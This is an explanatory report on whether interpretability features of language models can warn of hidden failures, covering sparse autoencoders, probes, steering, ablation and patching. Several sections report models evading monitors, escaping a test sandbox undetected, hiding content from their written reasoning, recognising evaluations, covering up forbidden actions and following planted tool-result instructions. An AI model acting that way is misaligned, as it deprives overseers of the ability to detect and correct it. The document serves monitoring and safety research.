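# Can internal features of AI models warn of hidden failures? Causal tests and the evidence so far

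## What are internal features, and what hidden failures might they reveal?

An internal feature of an AI model is a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers have isolated and matched to something recognisable, such as the French language, a toxic character or an unknown name. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, learn from examples, and nobody specifies in advance what any part of the network should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One hope is that a feature linked to a fault might become active before the fault shows in anything the model writes or does, so that developers could act on this warning before the fault causes damage.

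That hope can rest on three different claims: that a feature predicts a failure, that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour, and that the model itself uses the feature when it produces the behaviour. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Activations, and the trouble with single neurons

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds the result of its computation back in, so by the middle of the stack a token's list also carries information about the text before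 it and what is likely to come next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to human readers.

Reading the numbers inside a model one neuron at a time rarely works. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one of these numbers, and the same neuron may respond to legal boilerplate, Korean text and cake recipes. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a model trained on much of the internet has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron is used for several concepts.

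A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. This arrangement is called superposition. It is possible because, although only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at exact right angles to one another, vastly more can be at nearly right angles. Two concepts then interfere only slightly when they occur together, and any one stretch of text involves only a few of the model's concepts. If this picture is roughly right, researchers should look for directions rather than neurons, which is difficult because they only see several directions added together.

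### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The activations of one token at one layer form a vector x of n numbers, and the dictionary has m entries, with m much larger than n. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million entries, or latents, for the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

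The encoder comes first. It computes one strength for each entry:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc is a template that the encoder compares with the activations. The vector b_enc sets a threshold for each entry, and b_dec is a fixed offset, roughly the average activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry whose template does not match well enough is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the entries that are on:

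x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to entry i, held at length 1. Training adjusts the templates, thresholds, offset and directions over a very large number of tokens so as to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term is a penalty equal to λ times the total strength of the entries. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activations perfectly by using thousands of entries at once, which would be no easier to read than the neurons. The directions are held at length 1 because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. A higher λ gives fewer active entries per token and usually more legible ones, but a worse copy. Anyone who watches only the features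 will miss whatever ends up in the reconstruction error.

A toy example shows how a model can pack three concepts into two numbers and how an encoder can separate them again. A layer has only two numbers per token but must represent three concepts: legal language, French and insults. Their directions are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The offset and thresholds are zero, and the encoder's templates equal the directions. An insult of strength 2 gives x = (−1.2, −1.6). Comparing x with the three templates gives −1.2, −1.6 and 2.0, which ReLU turns into strengths of (0, 0, 2). The decoder then returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8), which is exactly x. The insult was spread across two numbers that each mixed several concepts, and it is now represented by one entry that stands only for insults.

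An insult of strength 1 inside legal language of strength 2 gives x = (1.4, −0.8). The comparisons are 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2, so only the legal entry switches on. The reconstruction is (1.4, 0), with a squared error of 0.64. The insult is missing from the features but still present in the activations. Whether training discourages this depends on λ. The true description, with strengths (2, 0, 1), has no error and a total loss of 3λ, while the shortened one has a loss of 0.64 + 1.4λ. At λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.30 and 0.78, so the true description has the lower loss. At λ = 0.5 they are 1.50 and 1.34, so leaving the insult out gives the lower loss. Even at λ = 0.1, an encoder retuned to catch this mixture would start to misread legal text in French, because two numbers cannot encode three independent strengths. Real layers have thousands of numbers, so this interference matters less there, but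 a feature that stays off is still weak evidence that the concept was absent.

Wang and colleagues credit the method to Cunningham and colleagues (2023), Bricken and colleagues (2023), and Gao and colleagues (2024). The two 2023 papers found readable features in small language models; Bricken's group at Anthropic used a transformer with a single layer. Gao's group at OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. They replaced the penalty on how strongly entries activate with a rule that keeps only the k strongest entries for each token.

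At the time, many researchers hoped that dictionaries like these would lead to a complete account of how a model works, but that ambition has since faded. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical benefits. Anthropic's team made a similar move over the following year. Researchers now use SAEs alongside newer tools for reading activations. One is the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which uses two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result closely matches the original activation. Another tool is the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer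 to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*.

### How a feature gets its label

The entries in a newly trained SAE are numbered but not named, so researchers name them using two kinds of evidence. They run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate an entry most strongly. They also compare the entry's direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token, to find which output words the direction favours. Wang and colleagues did both for ten entries of interest, combining their own reading with descriptions written by OpenAI's model o3, and chose names such as "toxic persona".

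Such a label is a hypothesis about what the entry tracks, and it can be too coarse. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to track green. The passages that activated them most strongly, and the words they made more likely, were all about green. Yet suppressing one feature changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature tracked green as a hexadecimal colour code.

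A probe starts from the other end. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect one property they have chosen in advance. To build a probe for insults, they would collect passages with and without insults, record the activations for each, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

comes out near 1 for the insults and near 0 for the rest. Like an SAE entry, the fitted w is a direction in activation space. The difference lies in where the labels enter. With a probe they come before training and decide what it looks for, while an SAE trains without any and the label comes last.

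Probes need labelled examples, and good ones are hard to get for a failure that nobody has seen. Researchers can write artificial examples, but the probe may then learn features specific to those examples instead of the failure itself. An SAE lets researchers search without first guessing what the failure is. Wang and colleagues could sort all 2.1 million latents by how much each one's activation had risen after a model's further training, and then interpret the top ones. However, an SAE may have no latent for a given failure, or may split it across several.

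### Four kinds of hidden failure

A hidden failure is a fault in a model that tests or monitors of its outputs do not reveal. There are at least four kinds, and an internal signal would have to detect something different in each.

A fault may be too rare to turn up in a test sample. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses will miss it about 99 times in 100, yet a service that answers a million requests a day will produce around ten cases daily. Finding no failures in 1,000 responses shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Features might reveal rare faults better because they vary in strength. If a model is close to misbehaving, a feature could be somewhat elevated across many harmless responses, even though a grader that reads the outputs would record no failures. Whether features behave this way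 needs testing, though Wang and colleagues report that their toxic persona feature sometimes signalled trouble before their sampled test did.

Other faults have not yet developed when a model is examined. Emergent misalignment, for example, is broad harmful behaviour that appears after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage incorrect answers, the models became more misaligned as training went on. A copy saved early in such training may behave well even if later copies will not. An observer would therefore want a feature that appears before the failure does. Such a precursor is hard to validate because there is nothing to check it against until the failure appears, which may never happen if training stops or changes.

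A concealed failure is already present, but the model's outputs hide it. The model may pursue a goal that it denies when asked, or leave the deciding consideration out of its written reasoning. Internal methods seem best placed to catch this kind of failure, because a goal that guides what the model does should leave some trace in its activations. Researchers test this by building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and checking whether investigators can find it. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave the personal view that hidden goals can usually be found today, either with tools that look inside the model or by writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. Taylor limited this to goals that the model is introspectively aware of, and added that conditions may be unusually easy for overseers at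 present. A planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, which nobody knows about in advance.

The last kind of hidden failure is one that doesn't appear in a test only because the model recognises that it is being tested. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model's activations suggested it believed it was being evaluated, although it never wrote this. They checked the finding with independent methods. Such a belief makes a clean test result less informative, because the test no longer shows how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The belief is not itself a fault, and the model may behave just as well outside tests. The signal to watch for is therefore recognition of the test, which can be present in the activations without any sign of misbehaviour.

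The cases can overlap. A failure may be rare in testing precisely because the model recognises most tests.

### Early by which clock?

A warning is a signal that comes before something else, and published work uses at least three clocks.

Within one response, warning time is measured in tokens. An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line, usually processes many tokens before it issues a command. If a feature rises during those tokens, there is time to block the command. A feature that rises only as the agent issues the command gives no warning, though it may still be a useful detector.

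Warning signs can also emerge more slowly, over the course of training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and can compare a feature's average strength from one to the next. A shift counts as early if it appears at a checkpoint where the model still passes its behavioural tests. If the set of test questions is small or carelessly made, almost any signal will look early.

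Finally, a finding can count as early if developers make it before the model's public release, even if the fault is fully formed by then. The Opus 4.6 audit is an example.

How many false alarms people can tolerate also depends on when the signal is used. Suppose a live monitor checks a million responses, 100 of them bad. If it catches 90 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which fewer than one in a hundred will be real. The same signal could still be useful in an audit before release, where investigators would use it only to decide which transcripts to read first.

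### Why the question is pressing now

Most oversight of AI models today works on text and actions. Many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text they produce while working on a problem, and a second AI model can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, recommended this kind of monitoring as promising but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that even a weak monitor improves when it can read the chain of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

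In the first days of December 2026, two groups reported that models are getting harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) summarised AISI's tests of leading models before release and concluded that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) set out the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning is more able to reach a bad decision without leaving a trace in its text.

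A second test placed models in a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program may reach, and had them try to get out while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all episodes. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

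AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were given explicit instructions, so the tests do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of episodes. AISI still regards monitoring as useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but according to 凤凰网科技 its researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

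The next day, Lindsey (2026) gave the same concern in *Interpretability team priorities update* as a reason for Anthropic's change of direction. Lindsey wrote that models may do more of their thinking internally without putting it into words, which makes methods that directly inspect activations more urgent. Incidents had added to this urgency, including attempts by models to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. OpenAI's researchers had made a compatible forecast in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect models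 to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

These results show why people want a way to catch what the text leaves out, but none of them shows that features would do it. Activations may also become harder to interpret. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026 and based partly on 25 expert interviews, lists internal activations as one of four surfaces on which oversight depends, along with the chain of thought, external actions and the messages agents send each other. AISI concluded that oversight through all four relies on properties of current models that may not last, including internal representations that humans can interpret.

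## Must a feature cause a failure in order to warn of it?

On one view, a feature only needs to predict a failure to warn of it, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. If a feature reliably rises before a model misbehaves, developers could act on the warning even if suppressing the feature changed nothing. The opposing view is that people learned to trust barometers by comparing them with many visible storms, while hidden failures provide few confirmed cases to check a feature against. Without that record, evidence that the feature helps to produce the failure may be the best reason available for trusting it.

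### When prediction is enough

A feature can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, even in very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training strings equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match one opened earlier. Every model scored at least 99 per cent on ordinary strings, so those answers did not show which rule it had learned. The difference appeared only on strings such as "))((", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

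Li and colleagues looked for clues in the attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. In some models, a head treated positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones differently from the rest. Models with such a head, identified on ordinary strings alone, usually followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. The researchers then removed the pattern by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. In models with one type of head, this lowered accuracy on the nesting rule, as expected if the head were helping. In models with the more common type, accuracy rose, so that head had been interfering with the rule even though its presence predicted that a model would follow it.

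The experiment also gives a reason for caution about causal tests. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Running the ablation on ordinary strings would therefore have revealed little about what the heads did on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a signal is good enough if it predicts, whether or not it is part of the mechanism. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, where they compare their method to medical biomarkers. Without reverse-engineering the network, they found that the geometry of an image classifier's activations on familiar objects consistently predicted poor performance on unfamiliar ones.

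These results show that a feature can be a useful predictor of a failure without causing it. But Li and colleagues had 270 models and could look up which rule each one followed. Someone searching for a concealed goal may have only one model and no record of what its goals are.

### What causal evidence adds when labels are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, so an output can mislead people without being strategically deceptive. In one of their examples, other researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any explicit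 mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor or may simply have acquired a habit, and the summaries aren't enough to tell which. Role-play is also hard to label, because a model told to act as a liar may only be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case a false statement isn't a lie. Smith and colleagues think that deliberately trained model organisms help, but that much the same doubts apply to them.

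When labelled failures are scarce, latents are also more likely to match them by chance. Suppose investigators have ten confirmed failures and ten ordinary cases, and they search the 2.1 million latents in the dictionary that Wang and colleagues used. A latent with random strength would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten failures above all ten ordinary cases, so about eleven latents would separate the cases perfectly by accident. Real latents are off most of the time and many are related to one another, so the true number would differ, but a search this wide can easily find accidental matches. Steering or ablating each candidate would help to identify them without using more labelled failures, because there is no particular reason to expect a latent that matched the twenty cases by accident to change the behaviour.

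The other worry is that a signal that only correlates with failure will stop working when conditions change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct by predicting whether its answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two bounds. An ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.955. AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers changed the currency format, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627.

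Their alternative, counterfactual simulation, first locates the part of the activations that carries an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. It then copies that part from a new input into runs on inputs the model is known to handle correctly, and checks whether the output changes as it should. On the price task, this method's AUC fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. It came first in eight of ten altered conditions, and its average AUC was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. It also needs no examples of wrong answers, which matters when failures are rare.

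This is the best evidence that causal knowledge can replace labels, but it has limits. Applying an ordinary probe to the causally located activations helped on some tasks and made almost no difference on others, so much of the gain came from running a new intervention for every prediction. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues also knew in advance how a correct solution should work, so they could treat a departure from it as a warning, but nobody has a comparable description of how a model without a hidden goal should work.

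### A perfect detector with little control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared detection with control in Gemma 2-2B-it, a small model from Google. They asked it 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 of 26 onwards, a probe on its activations separated the two sets of questions with an AUC of 1.000. A single SAE latent at layer 22 did nearly as well, activating for 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

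In the intervention tests, amplifying the latent up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused to answer, and neither did ablating the 500 neurons that best separated the two groups. The difference between the groups' average activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model fabricate more. The directions that reduced fabrication came from the model's output vocabulary. One that favoured cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" cut it from about 70 to about 40 per cent.

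Galeone and colleagues summarise the gap with a cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, between the cautious-opening direction, which is also a near-perfect detector, and a direction that promotes refusal words. In three other small models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.20. It would be a mistake to read much into the exact number.

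The two word lists share "I" and "The", which alone raises the cosine. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For comparison, they tested output format, where one direction both detected and controlled whether Gemma wrapped its JSON in markdown fences. A second format detector, built from activations, was nearly at right angles to that direction too.

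Tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal partly closed the gap. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions, with one false alarm in 55 real questions. However, those increases are relative to no intervention. Only one test, on 20 invented entities, included both the tilted and untilted directions. The tilted direction produced 90 per cent refusals and the untilted one 85 per cent, a difference of one question.

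A signal can track a risky condition perfectly and still have little effect on behaviour. But the condition here is an invented name in the question, which doesn't always lead to a fabricated answer. In Gemma, roughly three in ten of the detector's alarms would be followed by an acceptable refusal. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, so a similar detector in that model would raise only false alarms.

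A medical study shows the same distinction. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear classifier on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B told hazardous clinical cases from benign ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap, although an AUC and a catch rate measure different things. Another direction in the activations is more relevant to early warning because it separated the hazards the model would go on to report from those it would miss. Its AUC was 0.814, so predicting the failure was harder than detecting the hazardous cases in which it could occur.

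### Forecasting errors before asking the question

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, try to predict which combinations of ideas a model will get wrong without running those combinations. Their starting point is superposition. If a model stores two concepts in directions that are close together, the concepts may interfere when a task needs both. For n directions a₁ to aₙ, they define compositional interference as

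CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summing over every j other than i

With two concepts, this measure is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at right angles, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 if they coincide. To predict performance on "birth year of the author of 1984", the researchers run "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately, record the activations at the last token of each, and subtract the average for similar prompts. They use only pairs in which the model answers both parts correctly, so any error must come from combining them.

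Llama-3.2-3B did worse on two-step questions of this kind as interference rose. The correlation was −0.855, but it was calculated on questions grouped into bins, which averages away most of the variation between individual questions. Correlations for single items were much weaker in the toy transformers that Lu and colleagues trained to follow commands such as "jump twice". They ranged from −0.07 to −0.28 in the models trained on 4 per cent of the possible commands. The score still ranked errors better than the baseline in every toy model whose accuracy was neither very low nor near perfect. It gave similar results for two-step questions in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. For factual recall in other languages, it beat the baseline in every language on Llama-3.2-3B and in every language except Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B.

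Lu and colleagues did not intervene on any features. They worked with ordinary residual-stream activations, without an SAE, and changed the geometry of the toy models only indirectly, through model size and training data. Interference may cause the errors, as they propose, or poorly learned concepts may produce both the small angles and the errors. In the toy models, they ruled out some alternative explanations, including command length and how often concepts occurred together in training. The remaining doubt would matter to anyone who hoped to repair a model by moving its concepts apart, but it matters little for choosing which questions to test, because a wrong forecast only wastes a test.

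The method still uses some labels, since the researchers chose the layer with a 10 per cent validation set. It predicts ordinary mistakes, which a tester can recognise after asking the question. There is no evidence yet that it would find a concealed goal.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Two position papers argue that researchers should be clearer about which kind of claim they are making. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder, using refusal as an example. If certain activations predict whether a model will refuse, that association shows only that refusal can be decoded from them. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is an intervention effect for the prompts tested. The top rung is a counterfactual about one case, such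 as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which it gave harmful help. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they mean, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot rule out. They also reply to the pragmatic turn in interpretability, in which researchers judge methods by measurable results on practical tasks. They welcome success on a task, but argue that causal analysis helps specify when that success should carry over to new conditions, which anyone relying on an early warning needs to know.

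In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers publishing a claim say whether it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For an SAE, the assumptions include that the dictionary recovers the directions the model uses, that each feature is a single unit, and that no causally relevant feature is missing. These assumptions are open to challenge. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

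Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it. A second audit, of 30 papers, reached the same main result, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has a section on assumptions. The first sample was small and hand-picked, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts, though, and what it requires of a warning depends on what the researcher claims. A researcher who claims only that a feature predicts failures can leave open whether the dictionary is the right one, but must say on which inputs the prediction holds. One who cites steering as a reason to trust the warning elsewhere is making a causal claim and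 should defend its assumptions. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, further divide causal claims into claims about control, sufficiency and use.

### False alarms and lead time

Even strong causal evidence doesn't tell an operator how often a feature would raise false alarms. A steering experiment shows what happens when researchers turn a feature up, but the false-alarm rate depends on how often the feature is high in harmless episodes without steering. For example, turning up a forgery feature might make a model forge documents, but the same feature might also be active whenever a user asks about the history of forged paintings.

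The rarer the failure, the more the false-alarm rate matters. If a fraction p of episodes fail, and a monitor catches a fraction c of the failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Take the earlier example of a monitor that catches 90 of the 100 failures in a million episodes, and vary its false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
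|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the failure rate for about half the alarms to be real. An AUC cannot show whether a monitor meets that standard, because it averages over every threshold.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that read the activations of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B just after the agent had received a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction. The monitor predicted with an AUC of 0.922 whether the agent would carry out the instruction, but when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Thresholds set to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 18.7 and 20.0 per cent on the test data for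 two versions of the monitor. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 positive cases, and so treats the result as under-supported. In two other settings, monitors that combined activations with text did better, catching 64 and 72 per cent of positive cases at the 5 per cent setting.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless checks and the checks are independent, an episode with 20 harmless checks has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The share of alarms that are real also depends on which harmless runs are included. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with attacks making up 2 per cent of runs, 11.7 per cent of one detector's alarms were real when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 per cent when they were all difficult.

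False-alarm rates can at least be measured without any failures. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases, m, needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent takes at least 59 cases, and a limit of 0.01 per cent takes 29,956. If one episode in 10,000 fails, a sample of 29,956 episodes from real use will contain about three failures that nobody has noticed. With the minimum sample, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at the highest score in it. If an unnoticed failure has that score, the monitor will miss later failures that score no higher. The catch rate is even harder to establish, because measuring it requires confirmed failures. A monitor that catches ten out of ten could have a true catch rate as low as 74 per cent, at the same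 level of confidence.

Researchers also have to measure lead time directly. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret that the second agent's operator had told it to protect. A probe read the second agent's activations before each of its outputs. On new conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82 per cent of the outputs that leaked the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5 per cent of outputs in conversations where nobody asked for the secret. It was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round, and weak at predicting whether a conversation would ever end in one, so the warning came just in time to block the message. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most of the harmless conversations. The probe also flagged disclosures that the operator's rule allowed,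 which suggests that it was detecting a coming disclosure more than a coming violation.

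## How is a feature shown to drive a behaviour?

Researchers show that a feature drives a behaviour by changing the feature while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. A model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations each time it processes the same text, so researchers can rerun an input with one internal value altered and attribute any difference in the output probabilities to that change. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody who studies the weather or an economy has such exact access. The hard part is choosing the new value and deciding what to compare the result with.

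The four standard methods are steering, ablation, patching and attribution. In the formulas below, x is again the vector of activations at one token and layer, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction, a vector of length 1.

### Steering

Steering replaces x with

x + αdᵢ

and lets the model carry on from there. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers usually apply the change while the model writes its answers, then have people or another model grade them. If the graded behaviour changes, the direction can control it, although a large α may take the activations outside their natural range, where the model's reaction may have little to do with its ordinary workings.

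Steering any feature strongly enough disrupts a model, which may then give more bad answers simply because all its answers have become worse. Researchers therefore usually steer with randomly chosen features as well, and count only effects larger than those the random features produce. It also helps to suppress the feature in a model that has the fault and amplify it in one that does not.

### Ablation

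Ablation takes a feature's contribution away. Zero ablation replaces x with

x − fᵢdᵢ

and mean ablation replaces it with

x − (fᵢ − f̄ᵢ)dᵢ

where f̄ᵢ is the feature's average strength over some set of inputs. Both formulas leave the rest of x alone, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) follows this practice, ablating a latent at every token except the first. Replacing x with the SAE's own reconstruction, minus the feature, would mix the effect of the ablation with the effect of the reconstruction error.

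Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations. For an SAE latent, however, zero means "off", and the average over general text is usually close to zero. The average over a single task can be very different. If a feature has a strength of 5 on every coding prompt, replacing it with its mean over those prompts changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes it completely.

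If ablation weakens the behaviour, the model's output on those inputs depended on the feature. Geiger and colleagues note that such a test can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how. To check that the damage is specific, researchers ablate other features of similar strength for comparison, and also measure how ablating the original feature affects unrelated prompts.

A null result is harder to interpret. If the encoder has missed a concept, as it missed the insult inside legal language in the earlier toy example, ablating the feature subtracts nothing. Other parts of the model can also compensate for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that contribute little until researchers disable another head, then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, this made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so an important component could look less than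 a third as important as it was.

### Patching

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researchers save its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the researchers repeat the Colosseum prompt but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

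To patch a single feature from run A into run B, researchers replace x in run B with

x_B + (fᵢ(A) − fᵢ(B))dᵢ

They often report the result as a recovery score:

recovery = (M_patched − M_B) / (M_A − M_B)

M is a measure of the behaviour. The score is 0 if the patch leaves M unchanged and 1 if it closes the whole gap in M between the runs.

The choice of prompts controls for whatever the two prompts share. Both landmark prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching between them doesn't find the parts of the model that handle English or recognise a question about place. Heimersheim and Nanda show how changing the pair changes what the experiment tests. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version would locate where the model represents the language, while pairing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" would locate where it represents which fact is wanted.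 Patching also tends to disturb the model less than ablation does, because the inserted value comes from a real input.

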